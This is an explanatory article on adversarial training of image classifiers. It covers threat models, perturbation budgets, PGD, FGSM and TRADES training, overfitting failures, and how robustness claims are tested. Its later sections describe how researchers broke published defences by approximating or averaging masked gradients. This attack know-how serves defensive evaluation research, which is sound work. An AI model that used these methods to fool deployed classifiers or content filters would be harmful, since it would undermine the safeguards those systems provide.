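# Adversarial training of image classifiers and how to judge the robustness it gives

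## What can "robust" mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of multiplication and addition. Training sets the numbers in those chains, called weights, using many labelled pictures. The best networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but anyone who can inspect such a network can usually compute a change to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Adversarial training is a defence that trains the network on pictures altered in this way. Researchers call the resulting network "robust", but they also use that word for several other properties, and a network can have one of these properties without the others.

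### Networks and pictures

The network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

A convolutional network processes these values in layers. Each layer has small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, and applies each grid at every position in the picture. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a grid that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and the next layer repeats the operation on the results. Each number in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring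 pixels, and those in deeper layers depend on larger and larger regions. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Transformers, the other main design, cut the image into square patches. Every layer combines each patch's numbers with those of all the other patches, using mixing weights that it computes from the image. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer.

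Most experiments on adversarial training use one of two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers use has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers.

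### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, the search succeeded for every picture they tried. The paper prints a random selection of the altered pictures, which are hard to tell from the originals, and AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

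Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on a different set of pictures, which suggests that the errors are not a quirk of one particular network. They also compared the computed changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to 0%. The MNIST networks in that comparison were not convolutional, and the paper offers only preliminary qualitative results for convolutional ones.

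A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search with a single step. Training a network already requires a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and a way to compute how the loss responds to each number in the calculation. The "fast gradient sign method" computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the altered test pictures and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (Preprocessing had rescaled the pictures, so this ε is not directly comparable with the budgets below.) The success of such a crude method was evidence for the paper's proposed explanation, which the worked example below follows.

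### What the attacker may do

The claim that a network resists attack is empty unless it specifies which attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to give a threat model for every defence, stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Their reason is partly scientific, since without a threat model either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could.

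The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one in particular. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and gray-box cases fall in between. Black-box attacks are more practical, but researchers test mainly against white-box attackers because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone learns the secret. Carlini and colleagues cite the old rule of cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows the method.

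Capabilities are where the mathematics comes in. The attacker adds a change δ (one number for each pixel value) to the picture x, and a perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. Size needs a definition, and two are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the attacker may move every value in the picture, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
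- The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the total, and the attacker may spend it on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for networks that resist attack, set the now customary budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These values came from earlier researchers, who chose them so that no permitted change should alter what the picture shows.

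The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget may move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. This is also why Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defence.

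### Why the worst case is so much worse than the average

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a simple linear classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its input is a long enough list of numbers. Researchers had earlier guessed that the vulnerability came from the complexity of neural networks.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. If the total, called the score, is above zero, the classifier answers "cat". Otherwise it answers "dog".

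Now let an attacker change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker knows the weights, so to push the score up he raises each value whose weight is positive and lowers each value whose weight is negative. A single value contributes 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.00031, which is next to nothing. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they come to

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each sign. The changes are exactly as large as before, but now about half of the contributions push the score up and half push it down, and they mostly cancel. On average the score does not move. Its typical movement, one standard deviation, grows with the square root of the number of values:

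√3072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The ratio between the two is 3,072 / √3072 = √3072, or about 55.

If a cat picture has a score of 0.5, the attacker can bring the score to zero by moving each value by only a little over 4/255. Random signs at the full 8/255 would do so only if the change in score were nearly 29 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice. For one standard deviation of random change to reach 0.5, each value would have to move by 0.9, almost the whole way from black to white. A tester who tried random noise on this classifier would therefore conclude that it is extremely robust.

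The example is a little idealised, because values already near 0 or 1 cannot move the full amount in both directions, and equal weights are the attacker's best case under an ℓ∞ budget. If the weights followed a bell curve, the factor would be about 44. Under an ℓ2 budget, the factor is √3072 whatever the weights are. Under either budget, the factor grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388.

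Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this carries over to real networks, which are not linear, as long as the boundary between two classes does not curve too sharply near the picture. If the picture has d values, a change in a random direction must then be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change to flip the label. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights under two standard kinds of noise.

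Fawzi and colleagues also treated the cases in between, where the attacker chooses the worst change that combines only m randomly chosen directions out of d. The required length is then √(d/m) times the minimum. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest one, which may still be invisible on a large photograph. They checked the formula on four convolutional networks (LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet), using 1,000 pictures for each. The measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction on average, even at m = d/100. The networks are old and had standard training (ordinary pictures only), and a defence that bends the boundary would break the theorem's assumption. But a flat boundary is a good description of the networks in which people first found adversarial examples.

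More recently, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, for two-class convolutional networks with random weights, one step along the gradient flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the picture, and this is essentially the shortest that could work. The step succeeds because the network's score starts at a moderate size, its gradient is not small, and the gradient hardly changes over the short distance to the boundary, so a step against it keeps lowering the score until the sign changes. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes the popular ReLU function that replaces negatives with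 zero. The result does not directly cover trained networks, but it suggests that bad training data cannot be the whole cause of the weakness, since it is there before training starts.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Two percentages summarise how a network does without an attacker and with one. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to picture x, and let the test set consist of N pictures x₁, …, x_N that the network did not see in training, with true labels y₁, …, y_N. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

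clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker may choose a different δ for each picture, and a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but an attacker who stays within the budget can make it misclassify 4,000 of those. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because making no change is always permitted.

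Robust accuracy also differs from stability, which only requires that attacks not change the classifier's answer. No attack can change the answer of a program that labels every image "cat", but its standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both only 10%.

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set, but nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it in reasonable time as the network grows) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. An attack may fail only because it is weak, so the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, often a very loose one. The leaderboard lists clean and robust accuracy side by side,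 and *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of adversarially trained networks with their ordinary counterparts, takes both figures from there.

### Five standards

The first standard is robust accuracy within a budget, which researchers designed adversarial training to meet. It matters to security researchers and to engineers who worry about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but a strong attacker who searches for one and cannot find it provides real evidence that it is not there.

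The second category is attacks of other kinds. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ budget and may rotate the picture, shift its colours, or make a larger change than the defender planned for. Robustness to such attacks is a security question, though the familiar example of a doctored road sign may be a poor one because, as Carlini and colleagues remark, few people stand to gain money by crashing self-driving cars.

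The third kind is corruption robustness, which concerns unintentional changes to an image, such as sensor noise, blur, snow or heavy compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as average accuracy over a set of such corruptions, in contrast to the worst-case measure above. A related quantity, probabilistic robustness, is the chance that the classifier's answer stays correct under a random change drawn from a stated distribution.

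In a natural distribution shift, the photographs differ from those in training because they come from another year, country or kind of camera, not because anyone has edited their pixels. Robustness to this kind of shift matters most to people who must decide whether a network will keep working after its release.

The last standard is agreement with human judgement. Vision scientists ask whether a network relies on the same features as a person and makes the same mistakes, and many of them first saw adversarial examples as evidence that it does not. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people cope well with snow, blur and photo filters they have never seen before. However, Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that some adversarial examples can also fool people who see them only briefly.

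### Why one does not imply another

A network that gives the right answer under every change within a budget also gives it under any random noise within that budget. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the budget, and most of what happens to photographs falls outside it. Fog that brightens a dark patch by 80 of the 255 steps changes it by ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left, which a person would not notice, changes the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255 steps. Robust accuracy also concerns only small neighbourhoods around particular test pictures, so it does not measure how the network will handle a photograph of a different cat taken next year.

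The converse fails too, as the linear score showed. In an experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack gave essentially no protection against it. The fast gradient sign method caused errors on 86.2% of the test digits after training with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

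Agreement with human judgement is another separate property. A network might label every cow correctly because of the grass behind it, and measuring its accuracy on cows in fields would not reveal this. Conversely, a network that matched human judgement perfectly would mislabel the blurred pictures that people mislabel, which would lower its accuracy on those pictures.

The properties may still go together in practice, since a training method that removes one weakness may also remove others, but only measurement can settle whether it does. Croce and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling robustness to small ℓp changes (ℓp norms include ℓ∞ and ℓ2) "necessary but not sufficient", and Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a network without it will also fail under more realistic threats. This is hard to dispute when an attacker can edit pixels, but it need not hold when there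 is no attacker. The linear classifier with its score of 0.5 fails the ℓ∞ test at 8/255, yet random camera noise of that size would practically never make it mistake this cat for a dog.

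## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, and makes new ones against the current network at every step. These pictures can't be prepared in advance because the changes that fool a network depend on its weights, which change throughout training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with changes computed on a copy given standard training, and the network still classified 86.0% of the pictures correctly. When they computed the changes on the network itself, with the same number of attack steps, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

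### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of training as a single formula:

minimise over θ:  E [ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, L the loss, and E the average over pictures x with true labels y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause on a given picture. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Standard training minimises the average loss on the unchanged pictures.

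For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the best attack always shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, that shift is 0.96 at ε = 8/255, so a cat is safe only if its score is above 0.96. Doubling every weight does not help, because it doubles the shift along with the score. Training must therefore find weights that produce a large score for their size. A weight on a pixel value that carries little evidence may add more to the attacker's shift than to the score.

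Neural networks have no such exact answer. The loss has many peaks within the budget, and a search that climbs from one starting point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find changes that raise the loss much more than theirs did. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist, and a gradient search would probably miss those however often they restarted it.

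The worst δ changes when the weights change, so it is not obvious that the weight update can treat δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ maximises it. Neither condition holds here, since the ReLU function has a corner at zero and the attack finds δ only approximately. The practical justification is that the worst-case loss fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

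The formula also treats y as the correct label for every image within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives preliminary evidence that attacks during training sometimes produce images that no longer fit their labels, in which case training teaches the network a wrong answer.

### The training loop

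The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD takes small steps that raise the loss. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and +ε.
2. Run the network on the altered pictures and compute the gradient, which gives the response of the loss to each pixel value.
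3. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if not.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and keep every value between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times without touching the weights.
6. Compute the loss on the final pictures with their true labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into one update, δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε), where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture.

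For example, a red value might start at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the random start adds 3 and the loss keeps rising with this value, the next two steps bring the change to +5 and then +7. The third step would bring it to +9, but the projection cuts it back to +8, so the value stays at 108 until the gradient changes sign. The next step then takes the change back to +6. The sign sometimes flips because the other 3,071 values are changing too, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer do so, and a one-step attack cannot correct for that.

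For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255. These can move a value by at most 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 between −8/255 and +8/255. Ten steps, now the common choice, can take a value from any starting point to either end of that range. They started the search only once per picture in each epoch (one pass through the training set), because the picture would get another random start in the next epoch.

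The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a PGD attack with 20 steps. With standard training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every picture the same label, although standard training could make them accurate. They explain that the boundary between classes must now avoid a whole box around each picture, and a network with few weights may be unable to represent such a boundary.

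### One step instead of many

The attack takes most of the computing time, so researchers have tried to shorten it to a single step, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues: δ = ε · sign(∇L). This step finds the worst change exactly for a linear classifier, but it does so for a neural network only if the gradient stays much the same throughout the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD.

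Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". It happens suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed it when training ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone testing the network only with the attack used in training would have thought it had become much more robust.

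To see what had changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The network was still sensitive to small changes, but its gradient at the original picture no longer showed where the harmful ones were. One long step therefore landed somewhere harmless, while PGD, which computes a new gradient after each short step, still found harmful changes.

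The same thing happened in a network with a single layer and only four filters (grids of weights). One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the failure to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the single step from a random point, which adds little computation. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one-step training from the original picture gave 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. A random start gave 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. They suggested that the random start works because it gives the network more varied changes to learn from.

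Andriushchenko and Flammarion make a good case against that explanation. They ran ordinary PGD training but set every change to exactly +ε or −ε, which removed the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the unmodified method. They also observed that a random start makes the total change shorter on average, because some values begin on the wrong side and never reach the limit of ±ε. Training with a plain one-step attack, with the step cut to 7/255 and no random start, gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start (they stopped both runs early). On this account, the random start helps because a shorter change stays where the gradient is still reliable.

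A random start does not always prevent the collapse. In one set of experiments, it worked up to a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. It can also fail when training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, an extra term in the loss that penalises the network when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made one-step training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time saved. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes another remedy, N-FGSM, which drops the projection and uses a stronger perturbation. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes are what helps. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation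 and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to one-step examples that fail to do what the attack intended, and to shortcuts that let the network handle the training attack without becoming robust. His remedies suppress the failed examples or disturb the weights so that the shortcuts stop working.

Plain one-step training does not always lead to this collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not see it on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still list it among four main challenges in their survey *Adversarial Training*, along with computing time, unequal protection of different classes, and the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

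### The TRADES loss

The objective of Mądry and colleagues grades the network only on altered pictures. In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES that also looks at the original:

−ln p_y(x) + β · max { KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for picture x, and p_y(x) is the probability it gives the true class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The true label appears only in the first term, so the attack doesn't use it and searches for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original picture.

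The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes predictions that change under attack. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a cat picture and 0.6 under the worst permitted change. The first term of its loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and its divergence is about 0.23. A second network gives 0.6 in both cases, so its first term is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total loss (0.33 against 0.51). With β = 5, it has the higher one (1.24 against 0.51). The totals are equal when β is about 1.8. The loss of Mądry and colleagues would be the same for both networks, since both give "cat" a probability of 0.6 under attack.

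At β = 0, TRADES is standard training. As β grows, training reduces the network's confidence on unperturbed images in order to make its outputs change less when an image is perturbed. At very large β, a network could do well on the training objective by returning the same probabilities for every image.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, engineers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new pictures seldom suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can make a model less robust on new pictures. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error rate under attack on test pictures reached its lowest point, 43.2%. By the end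 of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on the training pictures was still falling. They called this "robust overfitting" and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results as robust accuracy under PGD (100% minus the error rate).

| Pictures | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
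| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and on ImageNet they varied by almost nine points in either direction, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The best figures slightly overstate robustness because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point. An unbiased figure requires choosing it on a separate set of images.

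The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when the model performed best. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, blanking out parts of pictures, and blending pairs of pictures, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. Training with extra unlabelled photographs could do better, although robust accuracy then varied widely from epoch to epoch. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the overfitting either.

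This result cast doubt on much of the progress of the preceding years. The published error rate for TRADES at 8/255 was 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement over ordinary PGD training, but it came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rate rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, and ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%. A comparison that stops one method at its best checkpoint and trains the other to the end mostly measures the effect of early stopping.

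Robust overfitting looks quite different from catastrophic overfitting because it is gradual and also affects training with many attack steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting for 200 epochs, but robust accuracy still fell slightly in long runs. They concluded that the two problems need separate remedies. Lin partly disagrees, arguing that in both cases the network memorises particular training patterns too thoroughly.

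Two further remedies are now standard. One, weight averaging, keeps a second copy of the weights that changes more slowly than the weights being trained. With a decay rate of 0.995, each update sets the copy to 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current weights, so it averages over roughly the last 200 updates. This smooths out the jumps between updates, and engineers use the averaged copy after training.

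The other remedy is to train on more pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and the network sees each one hundreds of times in a long run. Image generators can supply an unlimited number of new ones. In the experiments on which Bartoldson and colleagues based their scaling laws, the networks trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and, with rare exceptions, saw each picture only once, so they could hardly memorise them. But poor pictures from the generator limit how well a network can do, however many it trains on.

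### What it costs

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in one training step, in units of a forward pass (one run of the network on a batch). A standard step needs one forward pass, and a backward pass that costs about two more because it computes gradients for both the weights and the values inside the network. The total is 3. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, the count is:

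- 20 units for the attack, because each of its steps takes a forward pass and a backward pass that skips the gradients for the weights and so costs only one unit
- 1 unit for the output on the original pictures, which the attack needs for comparison
- 2 units for the outputs on the original and altered pictures in the loss
- 4 units for the final backward pass, which covers both sets of pictures

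That makes 27 units, nine times as many as a standard step. A more efficient program could save one unit by reusing the output on the original pictures. By the same count, ten-step training without TRADES would need 23 units, nearly eight times as many as a standard step, and one-step training would need 5. Wong and colleagues put one-step training at about twice the computation of standard training.

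Running times also depend on how well the rest of the training is tuned. Wong and colleagues list almost 83 hours for the original seven-step CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues. They cut seven-step training to 69 minutes by using a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. One-step training with these changes took 12 minutes. They describe one-step training as just as effective as PGD, which is true compared with the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues published. In Wong and colleagues' own faster runs, however, seven-step training reached 50.69% under attack and one-step training reached 46.06%.

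### A recent recipe

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues took most of their CIFAR-10 training settings from Wang and colleagues, who had led the RobustBench leaderboard, and chose the batch sizes and learning rates through trial runs.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet, a convolutional design with many filters per layer |
| Pictures | synthetic ones, with one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven in most of the final runs |
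| Attack in training | PGD, ten steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, random start |
| Loss | TRADES with β = 5, label smoothing 0.1 |
| Batch size | 1,024 for up to 10 million pictures, 2,048 above that |
| Learning rate | 0.3 for up to 10 million pictures, 0.2 for up to 200 million, 0.1 for 300 million |
| Weight updates | gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005 |
| Weight averaging | decay rate 0.995 |

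Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class from 100%, here to 91%, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Momentum carries part of each weight update into the next, and weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each update. The learning rate follows a cycle and ends with a smooth decline. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the finished networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than the attack used in training.

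Most of this recipe is ordinary deep learning. The attack and the second term of the loss make it adversarial, and they account for nearly all the extra computation per step. The real CIFAR-10 pictures are not essential, since one of the networks was trained on synthetic pictures alone and still did better than the previous record holder.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, try to remove both robust overfitting and the large swings in robust accuracy early in training. At the end of each epoch, they replace the weights with a mixture λ · (previous weights) + (1 − λ) · (current weights), and raise λ as training goes on. The next epoch starts from this mixture, whereas ordinary weight averaging only keeps a smoothed copy and doesn't affect training. They also add a loss term that compares the relative sizes of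 the network's scores on the original and altered pictures, since forcing the scores themselves to agree tends to reduce clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report higher robust accuracy for both convolutional networks and transformers. Their theoretical argument for the mixture is weaker than their experiments. They show that the network's output changes less from one epoch to the next when λ is close to 1, but a small learning rate also has this effect, and in Rice and colleagues' runs robust overfitting began just after the learning rate fell.

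## How is robustness to attack tested reliably?

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it. The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 58.6% robust accuracy. Its accuracy under four different attacks was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. The network withstood all four attacks on only 29.4% of the pictures. This is lower than the figure for any single attack because the attacks succeeded on different pictures.

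### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a network can look robust just because its gradient is useless to them, which researchers call gradient masking. Changes to the image that fool the network still exist, but a gradient-based search does not find them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attackers, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

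Some of the seven defenses used operations that have no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The designers reported 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 0%.

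Other defences made random choices on every run. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random parts of the network, so the gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient in the next. Averaging the gradient over ten runs before each step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. PixelDefend redraws the picture with an image generator before classifying it. This calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing by the time it reaches the input picture. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by approximating the gradient.

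The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step. A single-step attack such as FGSM can show that a network is vulnerable, but its failure doesn't establish that the network is robust, because the gradient may only be misleading at the starting point, as in catastrophic overfitting.

The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what was claimed. They argued that the method of Mądry and colleagues does not rely on masking, because gradient attacks succeed against it on some of the pictures and its designers had already run the relevant checks. Adversarial training can still mask gradients, though. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites experiments in which TRADES did so at certain combinations of batch size, β and learning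 rate.

The checks look for results that a properly working attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures. It should never fail, since it could replace the picture with another one.
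- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these is good evidence of masking, but a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network.

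### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Such tests were almost unknown in 2017. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with one, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all using only well-known techniques. Most of the defences added no robustness to the network they were meant to protect.

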